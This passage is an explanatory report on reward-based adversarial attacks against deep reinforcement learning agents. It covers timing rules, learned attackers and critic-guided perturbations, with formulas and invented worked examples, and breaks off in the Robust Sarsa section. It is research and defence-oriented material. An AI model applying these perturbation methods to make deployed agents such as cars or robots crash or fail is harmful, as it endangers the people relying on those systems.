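# Reward-based attacks on reinforcement learning agents: using expected future reward to choose adversarial perturbations

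## What the attacker changes, and why future reward matters

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible in its environment. An adversarial attack makes a trained agent act badly by slightly altering its inputs, often too slightly for a person to notice. In a reward-based attack, the attacker chooses each alteration by estimating how much reward the agent will lose over the coming steps, whereas simpler attacks aim only to make the next action go wrong. Most of the research uses simulations, either Atari video games, where the input is the screen image, or walking robots, where the inputs are positions and speeds. The research is motivated by concern about attacks on agents that might drive cars, trade on markets or monitor security systems.

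### Rewards, returns and values

At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state and picks an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. In Pong, for instance, the agent gains 1 for each point it wins and loses 1 for each point it concedes. The agent picks actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a when the agent sees s. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities, and tiny changes to a neural network's input can sharply change its output.

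The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one game, or one run of the robot). Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks them step by step:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. With γ = 0.99, even a reward a hundred steps away still adds more than a third of its value.

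Two functions describe how well an agent can expect to do. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, give the standard definitions. The value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s, whatever its policy would have chosen there, and follows its policy afterwards. The following equation links the two:

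$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma V(s') \,\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state, and the expectation averages over any randomness in the environment. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. An agent rarely knows V or Q exactly, so many training methods fit a second neural network, the critic, to estimate one of them from experience.

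The last quantity is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). Since V averages over the actions that the policy might take, the advantage measures how much better or worse one action is than the policy's average in that state. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same subtraction to falsified inputs, measuring how much more damage one input does than the attacker's average choice in the same situation.

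### The threat

The agent under attack, called the victim, has finished training, and its network weights are fixed. The attacker changes only the victim's observations, adding a perturbation to each one before the victim receives it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, illustrate this with a car that plans its route from a satellite position. Given a false reading, the car steers as if it were somewhere else and may hit a wall, although its true position has not changed. The reward and the next state still depend on the car's true state and the action it took.

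Zhang and colleagues formalise the attacker as a function that replaces the true state s with another state s̃ from an allowed set B(s). The victim then draws its action from π(a|s̃). The set must be limited, because an attacker who could show the victim anything would make the problem trivial. B(s) usually contains the observations within a distance ε of the true one, and ε is the attacker's budget for each step. The distance may be measured with the maximum norm, which prevents any single number in the observation from changing by more than ε, or with the Euclidean norm, which limits the total size of the perturbation. Some attackers also have an episode budget, which limits how many steps they may attack.

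In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) attacked Atari agents with budgets between 0.0002 and 0.005 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An ordinary digital image has 256 levels of brightness, so one level is about 0.004. Most of these perturbations are smaller than half a level and would vanish if the image were rounded back to its usual format. The attacker has to change the numbers that enter the network directly, because a sticker on the screen could not make such small changes. Since this requires strong access, the experiments are better evidence of how fragile the trained policy is than of what an outsider could do to a working system.

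A perturbation matters only through the action it causes. Sun and colleagues formalize this by noting that showing the victim s̃ instead of s has the same effect as replacing its policy at s with its policy at s̃. The attacker can therefore choose only among actions that the victim would take in response to some observation within the budget ε. If no such observation makes the victim brake, the attacker cannot cause braking in that state, however harmful it would be. A larger ε gives the attacker more actions to choose from. In an Atari game, choosing among actions instead of pixel changes also makes the problem much smaller, since a screen has thousands of pixels and the joystick has at most 18 actions.

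This threat differs from several related problems in the literature. In one branch of robust reinforcement learning, the adversary changes the environment itself, for example the mass of a robot's leg, and the agent still observes the true state. In two-player games, the opponent's actions change the true state of the world. The threat also differs from ordinary sensor noise, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because noise follows fixed probabilities, while an attacker picks the worst case.

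In a reward-based attack, the attacker falsifies what a trained agent sees and uses rewards, or estimates of them, only to decide how. The attack doesn't change the rewards themselves, unlike reward poisoning, which corrupts the rewards an agent learns from so that training produces a bad policy.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers sort attackers by their access to the victim. He and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one that knows the victim network's structure and weights, the training algorithm and the environment. Knowing the weights lets the attacker compute gradients, which show how changing each number in the observation would change the victim's output, and use them to find a perturbation that produces a chosen action. Sun and colleagues use the same term for an attacker that knows the victim's policy but has no model of the environment, and must learn how the environment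 works by observing states, actions and rewards.

"Black-box" also has two meanings. For He and colleagues, a black-box attacker cannot inspect the victim but can play in the same environment without attacking anyone. The attacker trains a substitute agent there, develops perturbations against it and hopes that they also work on the victim. The substitute can use a different learning algorithm from the victim's. Sun and colleagues use the label for an attacker who treats the victim and environment as one sealed system and learns from its responses to perturbations. This attacker does not need the victim's weights but must practise on the real victim, possibly for millions of steps, so results from the two settings are not directly comparable.

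A reward-based attacker also needs information about reward. He and colleagues consider this easy to get because an attacker can typically observe the victim's actions and the rewards that follow. That is true in a simulator but less obvious outside one, since a deployed car or robot may produce no reward signal. The attacker would then have to write a substitute, such as a penalty for every metre of progress.

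### The name

Researchers use different names for reward-based attacks. He and colleagues divide attacks on reinforcement learning agents into gradient-based and reward-based ones. They reserve the second label for attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error which perturbations lower the victim's return. They classify older methods that consult a value function, such as those that use it to find the moments when an attack hurts most, as gradient-based. Sun and colleagues call the trained kind "RL-based", and speak of the "optimal" or "strongest" adversary. They call attacks that treat each step separately "myopic", which makes the alternative non-myopic. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast "learning-based" attacks with "optimisation-based" ones. "Learned attack"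 is the plainest of these names. "Optimal" is the most misleading because, as Sun and colleagues explain, it describes the mathematical formulation, and a real training run may stop well short of the optimum.

This report uses the term "reward-based attack" more broadly than He and colleagues do. It includes attacks that use a critic's estimate of future reward without training an attacker, since both kinds measure a perturbation's value by how much reward the victim loses from that point on. Dividing attacks into gradient-based and reward-based works poorly because an attack can be both. For example, the method of Sun and colleagues, which He and colleagues class as reward-based, trains one component to choose the direction of the attack and then uses gradients to compute the perturbation. The two families differ in whether any part of the attack estimates later reward. An attack that contains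 no such estimate and aims only to change the current action is a one-step attack.

### A choice among four actions

An invented example shows what the estimate is for. The discount factor is 0.9. In the start state, the victim normally takes action a0, but the attacker's budget is large enough to induce any of four actions, a0 to a3. Each action gives an immediate reward and leads to state B, C or D. D is worth 10 to the victim and C is worth 4, whatever the attacker does there. B is worth 10 if the attacker leaves the victim alone there, but −20 if the attacker strikes again.

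| Induced action | Reward now | Leads to | Return if the attack stops now | Return if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 3 | D | 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 | 12 |
| a1 | 0 | D | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| a2 | 2 | C | 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 | 5.6 |
| a3 | 2 | B | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 | 2 − 0.9 × 20 = −16 |

An attacker who minimizes the victim's immediate reward induces a1. The victim earns nothing on this step, then moves to D and finishes with a return of 9. That is only 3 below normal, all of it from the reward missed on the first step.

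An attacker with a good critic of the victim's normal play does better. The critic estimates the clean value, which is the expected return if the attacker leaves the victim alone from the next step on. The fourth column lists these values, and a2 has the lowest. It gives the victim an immediate reward of 2 but leads to the poor state C, for a return of 5.6. The advantage of a2 is 5.6 − 12 = −6.4, compared with −3 for a1, so accounting for future reward roughly doubles the damage.

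The worst action for the victim is a3, because the attacker will keep interfering on later steps. Its attacked value, the expected return if the attack continues, is −16, which is 28 below the victim's normal 12. Judged by clean values alone, a3 looks like the least harmful deviation, with a clean value of 11 and an advantage of −1, because a victim that lands in B and meets no further interference will do nearly as well as usual.

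The value of a perturbation therefore depends on what the attacker can do later, even if the victim and the environment stay the same. If an episode budget allows only one attacked step, B is worth 10 again, so a3 barely reduces the victim's return and a2 is the best attack. Suppose instead that the attacker can strike again at B, but that this second strike works only with probability p and the victim plays on normally when it fails. The expected return after a3 is then 11 − 27p, which is below the 5.6 of a2 when p is above 0.2, so the attacker should lead the victim to B only if the second strike has a better than 20 per cent chance of success.

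The common one-step attack, which only pushes the victim off its preferred action, does not rank a1, a2 and a3. It can also perturb the victim when it should do nothing. Qiaoben and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which the routes to the best and worst squares overlap. On the shared stretch, the victim prefers to move right, which is also what an ideal attacker wants. An attack that pushes against the preferred action at every step therefore steers the victim away from the worst square.

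### Clean value and attacked value

The definition of attacked value follows the ordinary one closely. Once the victim's policy and the attacker's perturbations are both fixed, as Zhang and colleagues observe, they merge into a single policy, and the attacked value is the value of that merged policy. For the strongest attacker within the budget it satisfies

$$V_{\text{att}}(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})}\left[\, r + \gamma V_{\text{att}}(s') \,\right]$$

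The minimum runs over everything that the attacker may show the victim, the victim acts on what it sees, and the reward and next state come from the true state s. The same V_att stands on both sides, which is how the attacker's later moves enter the present choice. An attacker who minimises clean value puts the ordinary V on the right-hand side. (Zhang and colleagues also prove that one can compute the attacked value by repeated application of this equation.)

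Qiaoben and colleagues call the substitution of clean for attacked value the pessimistic assumption because, from the attacker's point of view, it is pessimistic to assume that the victim under attack will perform about as well in future as the victim left alone. They identify this assumption in several published attacks that choose target actions by their action values. They object that it contradicts those attacks' own results, since an attacked victim often ends up closer to the worst possible policy than to its normal one. They propose assuming instead that the victim will follow the worst policy from now on. In the four-action example, an attacker using that assumption correctly chooses a3. The attacker also chooses a3 when the second strike has only a 10 per cent chance, but this is a mistake because the victim's expected return is then 8.3, and a2 would have held it to 5.6. Neither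 assumption accounts for how much the attacker can achieve at B with the available budget.

Sun and colleagues prove that the clean estimate can mislead an attacker even when it contains no error. In their counterexample, the victim first chooses between two branches, then between a better and a worse outcome within the chosen branch. The first branch has the higher return under the victim's normal policy, so an attacker guided by clean action values pushes the victim toward the second. But the perturbation allowed by the budget does more harm in the first branch, enough to drop its return below that of the second, so the attacker has steered the victim into the safer branch. A more accurate critic would not help, because the critic's values are already exact for the normal policy, while the attacker needs the values under attack.

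Policies can also rank differently by clean value and by value under attack. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which the policy with the highest clean value earns a total reward of zero when an attacker shows it the wrong state at every step. A policy that acts at random earns less without an attack, but it earns the same amount under attack because it ignores what it sees.

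Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap between clean and attacked value. In any state, the gap is at most a constant times the largest shift that an allowed perturbation can cause in the victim's action probabilities, measured from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely different choice). The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward, which is 182 times that reward for γ = 0.9. This limit is loose. At γ = 0.9, no two returns can differ by more than 20 times the largest reward anyway, so the limit is informative only when perturbations shift the action probabilities by less than about 0.11. It does show why long horizons favour the attacker. At γ = 0.99 the constant is nearly 20,000 times the largest reward, so the limit guarantees some protection only if perturbations barely change the victim's action probabilities.

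Delay also makes attacks harder to judge from outside. Wu and colleagues note that a perturbation's effect may take several steps to appear, which complicates both designing and evaluating attacks. Someone who watched the victim take a3 would see it earn 2 instead of its usual 3, but would see nothing else wrong until it reached B.

Despite its faults, clean value is convenient because the victim's training often produces a critic that estimates it, and an attacker with white-box access can use that critic. No such critic exists for attacked value, which depends on an attack the attacker hasn't devised yet, so they have to work out the attack and its value together.

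## Using the value function to choose when to attack, 2017 to 2022

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) introduced the first attack on a trained agent's observations in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They applied the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which came from image classification, to every frame the victim saw, without estimating future reward. Over the next five years, several groups looked for the few frames in which a perturbation would do the most damage.

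### Perturbing every frame

FGSM needs a loss function, a number that is low when the network's output matches the correct answer. A game has no answer key, so Huang and colleagues treated the victim's own preferred action as correct, on the assumption that a trained agent plays well. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that makes the victim less sure of its choice:

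$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here η is the perturbation, x the observation, θ the victim's weights, y its output and J the loss. If the output were a weighted sum of the pixels, this perturbation would shift it by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The victim's input was four consecutive images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so pixel changes too small to see add up to a large change in the output.

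Attacking agents trained as deep Q-networks (DQN) takes an extra step. A DQN agent estimates the value Q of every action and takes the action with the highest value. A tiny change to the input usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient of the choice is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore used the softmax function to convert the action values into probabilities proportional to e^Q, and took the gradient of those probabilities. The victim still chose the action with the highest value.

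The attacked agents played Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and were trained either with DQN or with one of two algorithms that learn a policy directly, A3C and TRPO. With ε at 0.001, the return often fell by half or more. DQN agents were the most vulnerable. Perturbations computed on a substitute agent also worked, though less well. In most games, they reduced the return significantly even when the substitute and the target were trained with different algorithms.

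FGSM used this way is a one-step attack, so the victim may switch to an action almost as good as the one it preferred. The attacker also puts as much effort into a frame where the ball is far from the paddle as into one where the victim is about to miss it.

### Attacking when the victim expects to score

A3C trains a critic alongside the policy. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) used this critic to time attacks on an A3C agent playing Pong. At each frame, the attacker computes the critic's value estimate, V, from the unaltered image and adds an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.001 only if V exceeds 1.4. V is high when the critic predicts high future reward, so the rule was intended to disrupt the agent just before it scores.

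Kos and Song compared this rule with perturbing every tenth frame. The value rule altered 120 frames per episode and the fixed interval altered 125, but the value rule was much more effective, and the fixed interval did little harm. In a third version, the attacker computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new perturbation for every frame and required less computation, but it still altered every frame.

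The reuse result suggests another reason why the value rule works. A critic's estimate tends to change gradually, so the frames above 1.4 are probably consecutive, and perturbing consecutive frames may do more harm than perturbing the same number spread out, regardless of their estimated value. Attacking in bursts of the same length at random times would distinguish between the two explanations. The evidence is also limited to one game and one training algorithm, with a threshold set by hand.

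Even a perfect estimate of V would not reliably show when to attack, because V measures the victim's expected future reward without showing how much of it an attack could take away. In Pong, for example, V is high once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, but an attack can no longer change who wins the point. The attacker has to compare the expected future reward of the victim's possible actions to find out how much a perturbation can change.

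### The gap between the best and worst action

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, first wrote down the whole timing problem. The attacker chooses a switch b_t for every step, 1 to attack and 0 to wait, together with the perturbations, so as to minimise the victim's expected return. The switches may add up to no more than Γ, the episode budget. An episode of L steps has 2^L possible schedules, and each attack changes what the victim observes afterwards, so Lin and colleagues judged the problem too hard to solve directly. They replaced it with a rule that they called the strategically-timed attack. For an A3C agent, the attacker computes

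$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

and attacks when c(s) is at least β, a threshold. The quantity c is the action gap, the difference in probability between the victim's most and least preferred actions. In Pong, it is small while the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to get past the paddle. For a DQN agent, the attacker first turns the action values into probabilities with softmax. Raising β makes attacks rarer, but nothing in the rule enforces the limit Γ.

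At each chosen step, the attacker tries to make the victim take its least preferred action. Lin and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner method, a slower optimisation that searches for a small perturbation producing a chosen output. They let no pixel change by more than 0.007. They tested A3C and DQN agents on MsPacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and ChopperCommand. For each agent, they tried a range of thresholds and found the lowest attack rate that reduced the victim's reward as much as attacking at every step. This rate averaged 25 per cent of steps. An attacker would need similar trial runs to find the right threshold, β.

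The action gap means different things for the two kinds of agent. An A3C agent's probabilities contain no estimate of reward, and a well-trained agent may give 99 per cent probability to an action that is only slightly better than the rest. For a DQN agent, the difference between the highest and lowest Q is the clean loss from one forced mistake, so the gap does carry information about future reward. But softmax distorts this information by making the gap depend on the scale of the rewards. If two actions are worth 10 and 9, the gap is 0.46. If all rewards in the same game are divided by ten, the actions are worth 1 and 0.9 and the gap falls to 0.05.

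Duplicate actions further distort the gap between the probabilities of the victim's most and least likely actions. Kos and Song found that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects. A victim that splits its probability evenly between two equivalent "up" commands has a gap of at most 0.5, even when moving up is the only way to save the point.

### Steering towards a chosen state

In the enchanting attack, Lin and colleagues' second method, the attacker picks a target state and tries to bring the victim there in H steps. A neural network trained on video of the game predicts the screen that would follow a given sequence of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 such sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target, draws new sequences resembling those, and repeats. The attacker then perturbs the current frame to induce the first action of the best sequence.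 After the victim moves, the attacker plans again from the new state, in case the perturbation failed or the prediction was wrong.

Lin and colleagues generated targets by taking random actions for H steps from ten points in the game, to avoid choosing convenient ones. They counted an attack as successful if the final screen was within a fixed distance of the target. When H was below 40, more than 70 per cent of attempts succeeded in three of the five games. The exceptions were Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the video model's predictions were less accurate.

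An attacker using this method looks further ahead than one using the action gap, but doesn't estimate reward and so must already know which state is bad for the victim. The experiment measured whether the victim reached randomly generated states, so it doesn't show how much return such an attacker could destroy.

### Predicting the damage

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from Sun, Zheng and colleagues, used prediction to choose the moment as well as the action. In their critical-point attack, the attacker trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker lists every sequence of N wrong actions that the victim could take from now on, predicts the state M steps ahead for each sequence, and compares it with the state the victim would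 otherwise reach:

$$\text{damage} = \left| \, T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M}) \, \right|$$

T is a measure of danger that the attacker defines for the task, and s′ is the state after the attack. The attacker carries out a sequence if it scores above a threshold Δ, and otherwise waits a step and repeats the calculation.

In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, T was the car's distance from the centre of the track, N was 1 and M was 3. The attacker tried 200 steering angles at each step and predicted which moments were critical with 81.5 per cent accuracy. One well-chosen wrong turn usually made the car crash or lose control. The strategically-timed attack needed about 80 steps, a fifth of the episode, for the same effect. It struck mostly on straights, where the victim strongly preferred one steering angle but a mistake did little harm, while the critical-point attack struck near corners. This is the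 clearest evidence in the early literature that an agent can strongly prefer one action even when choosing another would do little harm.

The advantage was smaller in Atari games. The critical-point attack needed 2 steps in both Pong and Breakout, while the strategically-timed attack needed 6 in Pong and 5 in Breakout. The 6 steps in Pong were 9 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 67 steps, so the counts seem to cover a single rally rather than a full game to 21. They are not comparable with the 120 perturbed frames per episode that Kos and Song needed, although Sun, Zhang and colleagues present the two together.

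This precision requires a lot of data and computation. The prediction model learned from about 20 million frames of the victim's training, and for Atari it predicted the console's memory instead of the screen. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, lists the attack as needing one forward pass through the trained model, but predicting three steps ahead for 200 steering angles takes 600 predictions at every step. Someone also has to write T, and when Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried predicted reward instead, it became inaccurate as they predicted more steps ahead.

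### Why a threshold is not a plan

All these timing rules attack as soon as a score reaches a fixed threshold, which can waste a limited supply of attacks. In an invented example, a car passes through three situations in order, and the attacker may strike only once. For simplicity, later rewards are not discounted, and a strike at one step does not affect what the attacker could do at the others.

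| Step | Situation | Action gap | Return lost if the attacker strikes here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight road | 0.9 | 2 |
| 2 | Gentle bend | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | Sharp corner | 0.7 | 10 |

The best plan is to wait and attack at the corner, which causes a loss of 10. No threshold β on the action gap produces this plan, because any β low enough to trigger an attack at the corner also triggers one two steps earlier, on the straight. The attacker then uses its only attack for a loss of 2.

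Replacing the gap with an exact measure of damage helps less than one might expect. A damage threshold of 5 works on this road only because whoever set it knew that a corner was coming. On a road without a corner, the attacker would never strike. With a threshold of 2.5, the attacker uses its strike on the bend instead of the corner.

The attacker needs to know what a strike would be worth if saved. On the straight, an attacker with one strike left can save it for the corner, where it is worth 10. With two left, it will use one at the corner, so the other is worth 3 at the bend. With three left, the third is worth nothing later. Striking on the straight gains 2, so the attacker should do it only with three strikes left. Only the number of remaining strikes changes the decision, because the road, the victim and the action gap are the same in every case.

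That number therefore has to be part of the attacker's state. If V_k(s) is the victim's expected return when k attacks remain, then

$$V_k(s) = \min\left\{ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[r + \gamma V_k(s')\right],\; \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})}\left[r + \gamma V_{k-1}(s')\right] \right\}$$

The first term is the return if the attacker waits, and the second is the return after the most harmful perturbation within the budget ε, with one fewer attack left for later. V_0 is the clean value. If the attacker has enough attacks for every remaining step, V_k becomes the attacked value. If the episode ends at a fixed time, the state should also include the number of steps left.

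The equation also covers uncertainty about the road ahead. If the sharp corner appears only with probability q, an attacker at the bend with one strike left chooses between a certain 3 by striking now and an expected 10q by waiting, so it should strike now if q is below 0.3. The action gap contains no information about q. Qiaoben and colleagues similarly argue that strategically-timed attacks may miss the worst outcome because they usually do not infer how the environment changes from step to step.

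*Two Can Play That Game* (2018), a computer security study, had already included the remaining budget in the attacker's state. The budget is a fixed number of extra alerts that the attacker can send to a system that inspects signs of intrusion, and the reward is higher when the attacker saves more of them for the time that remains. The attacker adds work to a queue instead of altering an agent's observations, but it faces the same timing problem.

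### Learning when to attack

Sun, Zhang and colleagues' other method, the antagonist attack, replaces the prediction model and the hand-written measure of danger with a second agent trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, this agent, the antagonist, receives the current state and outputs a number p and a target action. If p exceeds 0.5, the attacker perturbs the observation to induce that action. The antagonist's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. (Other learned attackers perturb every step and have no timing to decide.)

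During training, the antagonist cannot attack again once it has used up its budget for the episode, which ranged from 1 to 5 attacks. Three attacks were enough to defeat the victim in Pong and Breakout, one more than the critical-point attack needed. In the simulated robot tasks, severely reducing the return took one attack in Hopper, two in InvertedPendulum, three in Walker2d and five in HalfCheetah.

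The training program counts the attacks, but the antagonist's input does not include the count. This matters little with a budget of one, because the antagonist's output has no effect after its single attack. With a budget of five, it must apply the same rule to its first attack and its last. It also learns from steps on which its choice had no effect because it had already used all its attacks. An antagonist that received the count as input might need fewer attacks than Sun, Zhang and colleagues reported.

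Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DQN attacker with only two actions, attack and do nothing. An existing method such as FGSM supplies the perturbation. They set no hard episode budget and instead built the cost of attacking into the attacker's reward:

$$r^X = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N_a}{N_s} - \frac{N_s}{N_t}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{R_u - R}{R_u - R_l}$$

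N_t is the number of steps so far, N_s the number attacked and N_a the number of attacks that changed the victim's action. R is the victim's score so far, and R_u and R_l are its upper and lower bounds. The attacker's reward is higher when it attacks rarely, its attacks often succeed and the victim's score stays low.

Li and colleagues round each fraction in the formula down to one decimal place, so an attacker that strikes on fewer than 10 per cent of steps receives no penalty for its attack rate. The reward also depends on the number of attacks made so far, but the attacker receives only the game's images. As with the antagonist, its input omits a number that its decision should depend on.

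They tested the attacker on Pong, Seaquest, Boxing, MsPacman and Fishing Derby with three perturbation methods. It scored higher than both constant attack and the strategically-timed attack in 12 of the 15 combinations, and tied or narrowly lost in the other three. These scores exaggerate its advantage because they are averages of r^X, which only this attacker was trained to maximise. The victim's score in Pong is easier to interpret. In a comparison of three attacks, the victim scored −11.44 under one that attacked on 4 per cent of steps and −9.38 under another that attacked on 56 per cent, which suggests that timing can matter more than the number of attacks.

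The attacker's learned behavior was specific to the game. The attacker trained on Seaquest scored 0.81 on Seaquest but only 0.04 on Pong, compared with 0.98 for the attacker trained on Pong.

Qiaoben et al. (2021), in *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also trained the timing separately from the perturbation, for tasks with continuous actions. They report that their attacker did more damage than one that attacked at every step. This is possible because the method of perturbation is fixed, and a one-step perturbation sometimes pushes the victim towards a better outcome. Skipping those steps makes the attack stronger and harder to notice.

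### Spreading a budget over time

An attacker may also have a limited total amount of perturbation to divide between steps. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) studies this case with an attacker who alters the victim's actions, for example by interfering with a motor, rather than its observations. The look-ahead attack has a budget B for a window of H steps. The attacker runs a copy of the victim and its environment through the window, computes a harmful change for each step, and shrinks the changes until their total size fits within B. Steps with larger computed changes receive more of the budget. The attacker applies only the first change, subtracts its size from B, shortens the window by one step and plans again.

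The baseline was a myopic attack that uses B/H on every step, where B is the total budget and H is the number of steps. The test agent landed a simulated spacecraft and was trained with PPO, another algorithm that learns a policy directly. With B = 3 and H = 5, only the look-ahead attack reduced the agent's return. At larger budgets both attacks reduced it and the look-ahead attack did more harm, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew because an attacker with a larger budget has less need to ration it. Spreading the same budget over ten steps generally weakened the attack.

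Lee and colleagues' attacker tracks its remaining budget, unlike the antagonist or Li and colleagues' attacker. But the budget resets after each window, so the attacker cannot save any of it for a better opportunity in the next one. In the published algorithm, the simulated copy also takes the victim's normal actions throughout the window. The attacker therefore plans later changes for the path an undisturbed victim would follow, and corrects the plan only after the real victim has left that path.

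## Using action values to choose the perturbation, 2018 to 2020

Most early timing rules used perturbations from existing methods such as FGSM, which push the victim off its preferred action regardless of which action it takes instead. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) used the victim's action values to choose the perturbation itself. Their method, the critic attack, appeared at a conference in 2018, and many later attacks built on it.

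### Looking for the worst action

Pattanaik and colleagues object that FGSM makes the best action less likely without necessarily making the worst one more likely. They define the worst action as the one with the lowest Q-value in the true state, and design their attack to make the victim take it. They also argue that Lin and colleagues did not need a video model to find harmful sequences of actions, because a trained agent's value function already contains information about which actions turn out badly.

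The simplest version uses no gradients. The attacker samples several random perturbations of the true state, finds the action the victim would take in response to each, and looks up that action's Q-value in the true state. It then gives the victim the observation that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value. Because the attacker scores only actions the victim would take, it wastes no effort on actions it cannot induce within the perturbation budget.

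In the gradient version, the attacker first finds the worst action, a_w. It then tries several steps of random length in the direction that reduces the loss −log π(a_w|s), which falls as the victim becomes more likely to take a_w. It again keeps the candidate with the lowest Q in the true state.

Pattanaik and colleagues compared the attacks on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. They trained the victims with double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation of Q. The gradient version did the most damage, followed by random sampling and then FGSM. A fourth attack followed the gradient for as many steps as the others drew samples, then used the final point without comparing candidates. It did less damage than random sampling, which suggests that checking each candidate against Q matters at least as much as searching in a good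 direction. But the victims' inputs contained only four numbers in the pole task and two in the car task, so a few random samples covered the possibilities far better than they would on an Atari screen.

### Keeping the true state fixed

An attacker cannot list every action of a robot whose motors accept any force within a range. For such tasks, Pattanaik and colleagues attacked agents trained with DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to output a single action, π(s), and a critic to estimate Q(s, a). They let s vary in Q(s, π(s)) and followed the resulting gradient, which is the sum of two terms:

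$$\nabla_s Q(s, a) + \nabla_a Q(s, a)\,\nabla_s \pi(s), \qquad a = \pi(s)$$

Zhang and colleagues pointed out a mistake in this formula. The symbol s plays two roles in Q(s, π(s)), as the state the victim is in and as the observation it acts on, and the attacker controls only the observation. The first term measures how the victim's prospects would change if it were really somewhere else. The corrected attack removes that term by holding the true state fixed:

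$$s^{k+1} = s^k - \eta \, \mathrm{proj}\left[\nabla_{s^k} Q\left(s^0, \pi(s^k)\right)\right]$$

Here s⁰ is the true state, and k counts the steps of the search, all within one time step of the environment. At each step, the attacker computes how a small change to the false observation s^k would change the victim's action, and how that would affect the expected return from s⁰. The attacker then moves the observation by a step of size η in the direction that lowers the expected return, and proj keeps it within the budget. After K steps, the victim receives s^K. Zhang and colleagues found that this form worked better than the original.

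If the victim always takes the action π(s), then Q(s, π(s)) is V(s) by definition, so the original, uncorrected gradient leads towards false observations with a low V. These situations would be bad if they were real, but showing one to the victim may do little harm. In the following invented example, a car is in the middle of its lane with a wall on its right, and the budget allows two false observations.

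| What the car observes | What it does | V of the observed state | Q of the action in the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane (true) | Drives straight | 10 | 10 |
| Right beside the wall | Steers left | 4 | 9 |
| Far left of the lane | Steers right | 9 | 1 |

An attacker who minimises V alters the car's observation so that the car appears to be beside the wall. The car steers away and loses almost no reward. An attacker who minimises Q in the true state makes the car appear to be too far left. That position is harmless and has a high value, but the car responds by steering into the wall.

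Pattanaik and colleagues' final check limits the damage from their mistake, because it scores each candidate by Q in the true state. However, all the candidates lie along one line, whose direction comes from the faulty gradient. Their comparison of attacks does not show how much the error matters, since it used double DQN agents, whose loss does not contain it.

The problem is harder to avoid with PPO, because its critic learns V and not Q. Zhang and colleagues extended the critic attack to PPO agents by searching for the observation with the lowest V, while acknowledging that this does not fit the threat. (The objection assumes a memoryless victim, since an agent with memory may also act on a false observation at later steps.)

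### Training a separate critic

Zhang and colleagues list three weaknesses of the critic attack. First, the attack is weak when the critic is inaccurate or overreacts to tiny changes, because the critic then gives the attacker a useless direction. Second, the critic is only needed during training and the victim does not use it when it acts, so an agent can appear robust only because its critic is bad, even though its policy is as fragile as any other. Third, algorithms such as PPO and TRPO do not learn Q.

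Their first reply was the Robust Sarsa attack, in which the attacker trains a new critic for the finished victim. The attacker runs the victim without perturbations and records each state s, action a and reward r, together with the next state s′ and next action a′. (The initials of these five items, state, action, reward, state, action, give Sarsa its name.) The new critic learns by minimising

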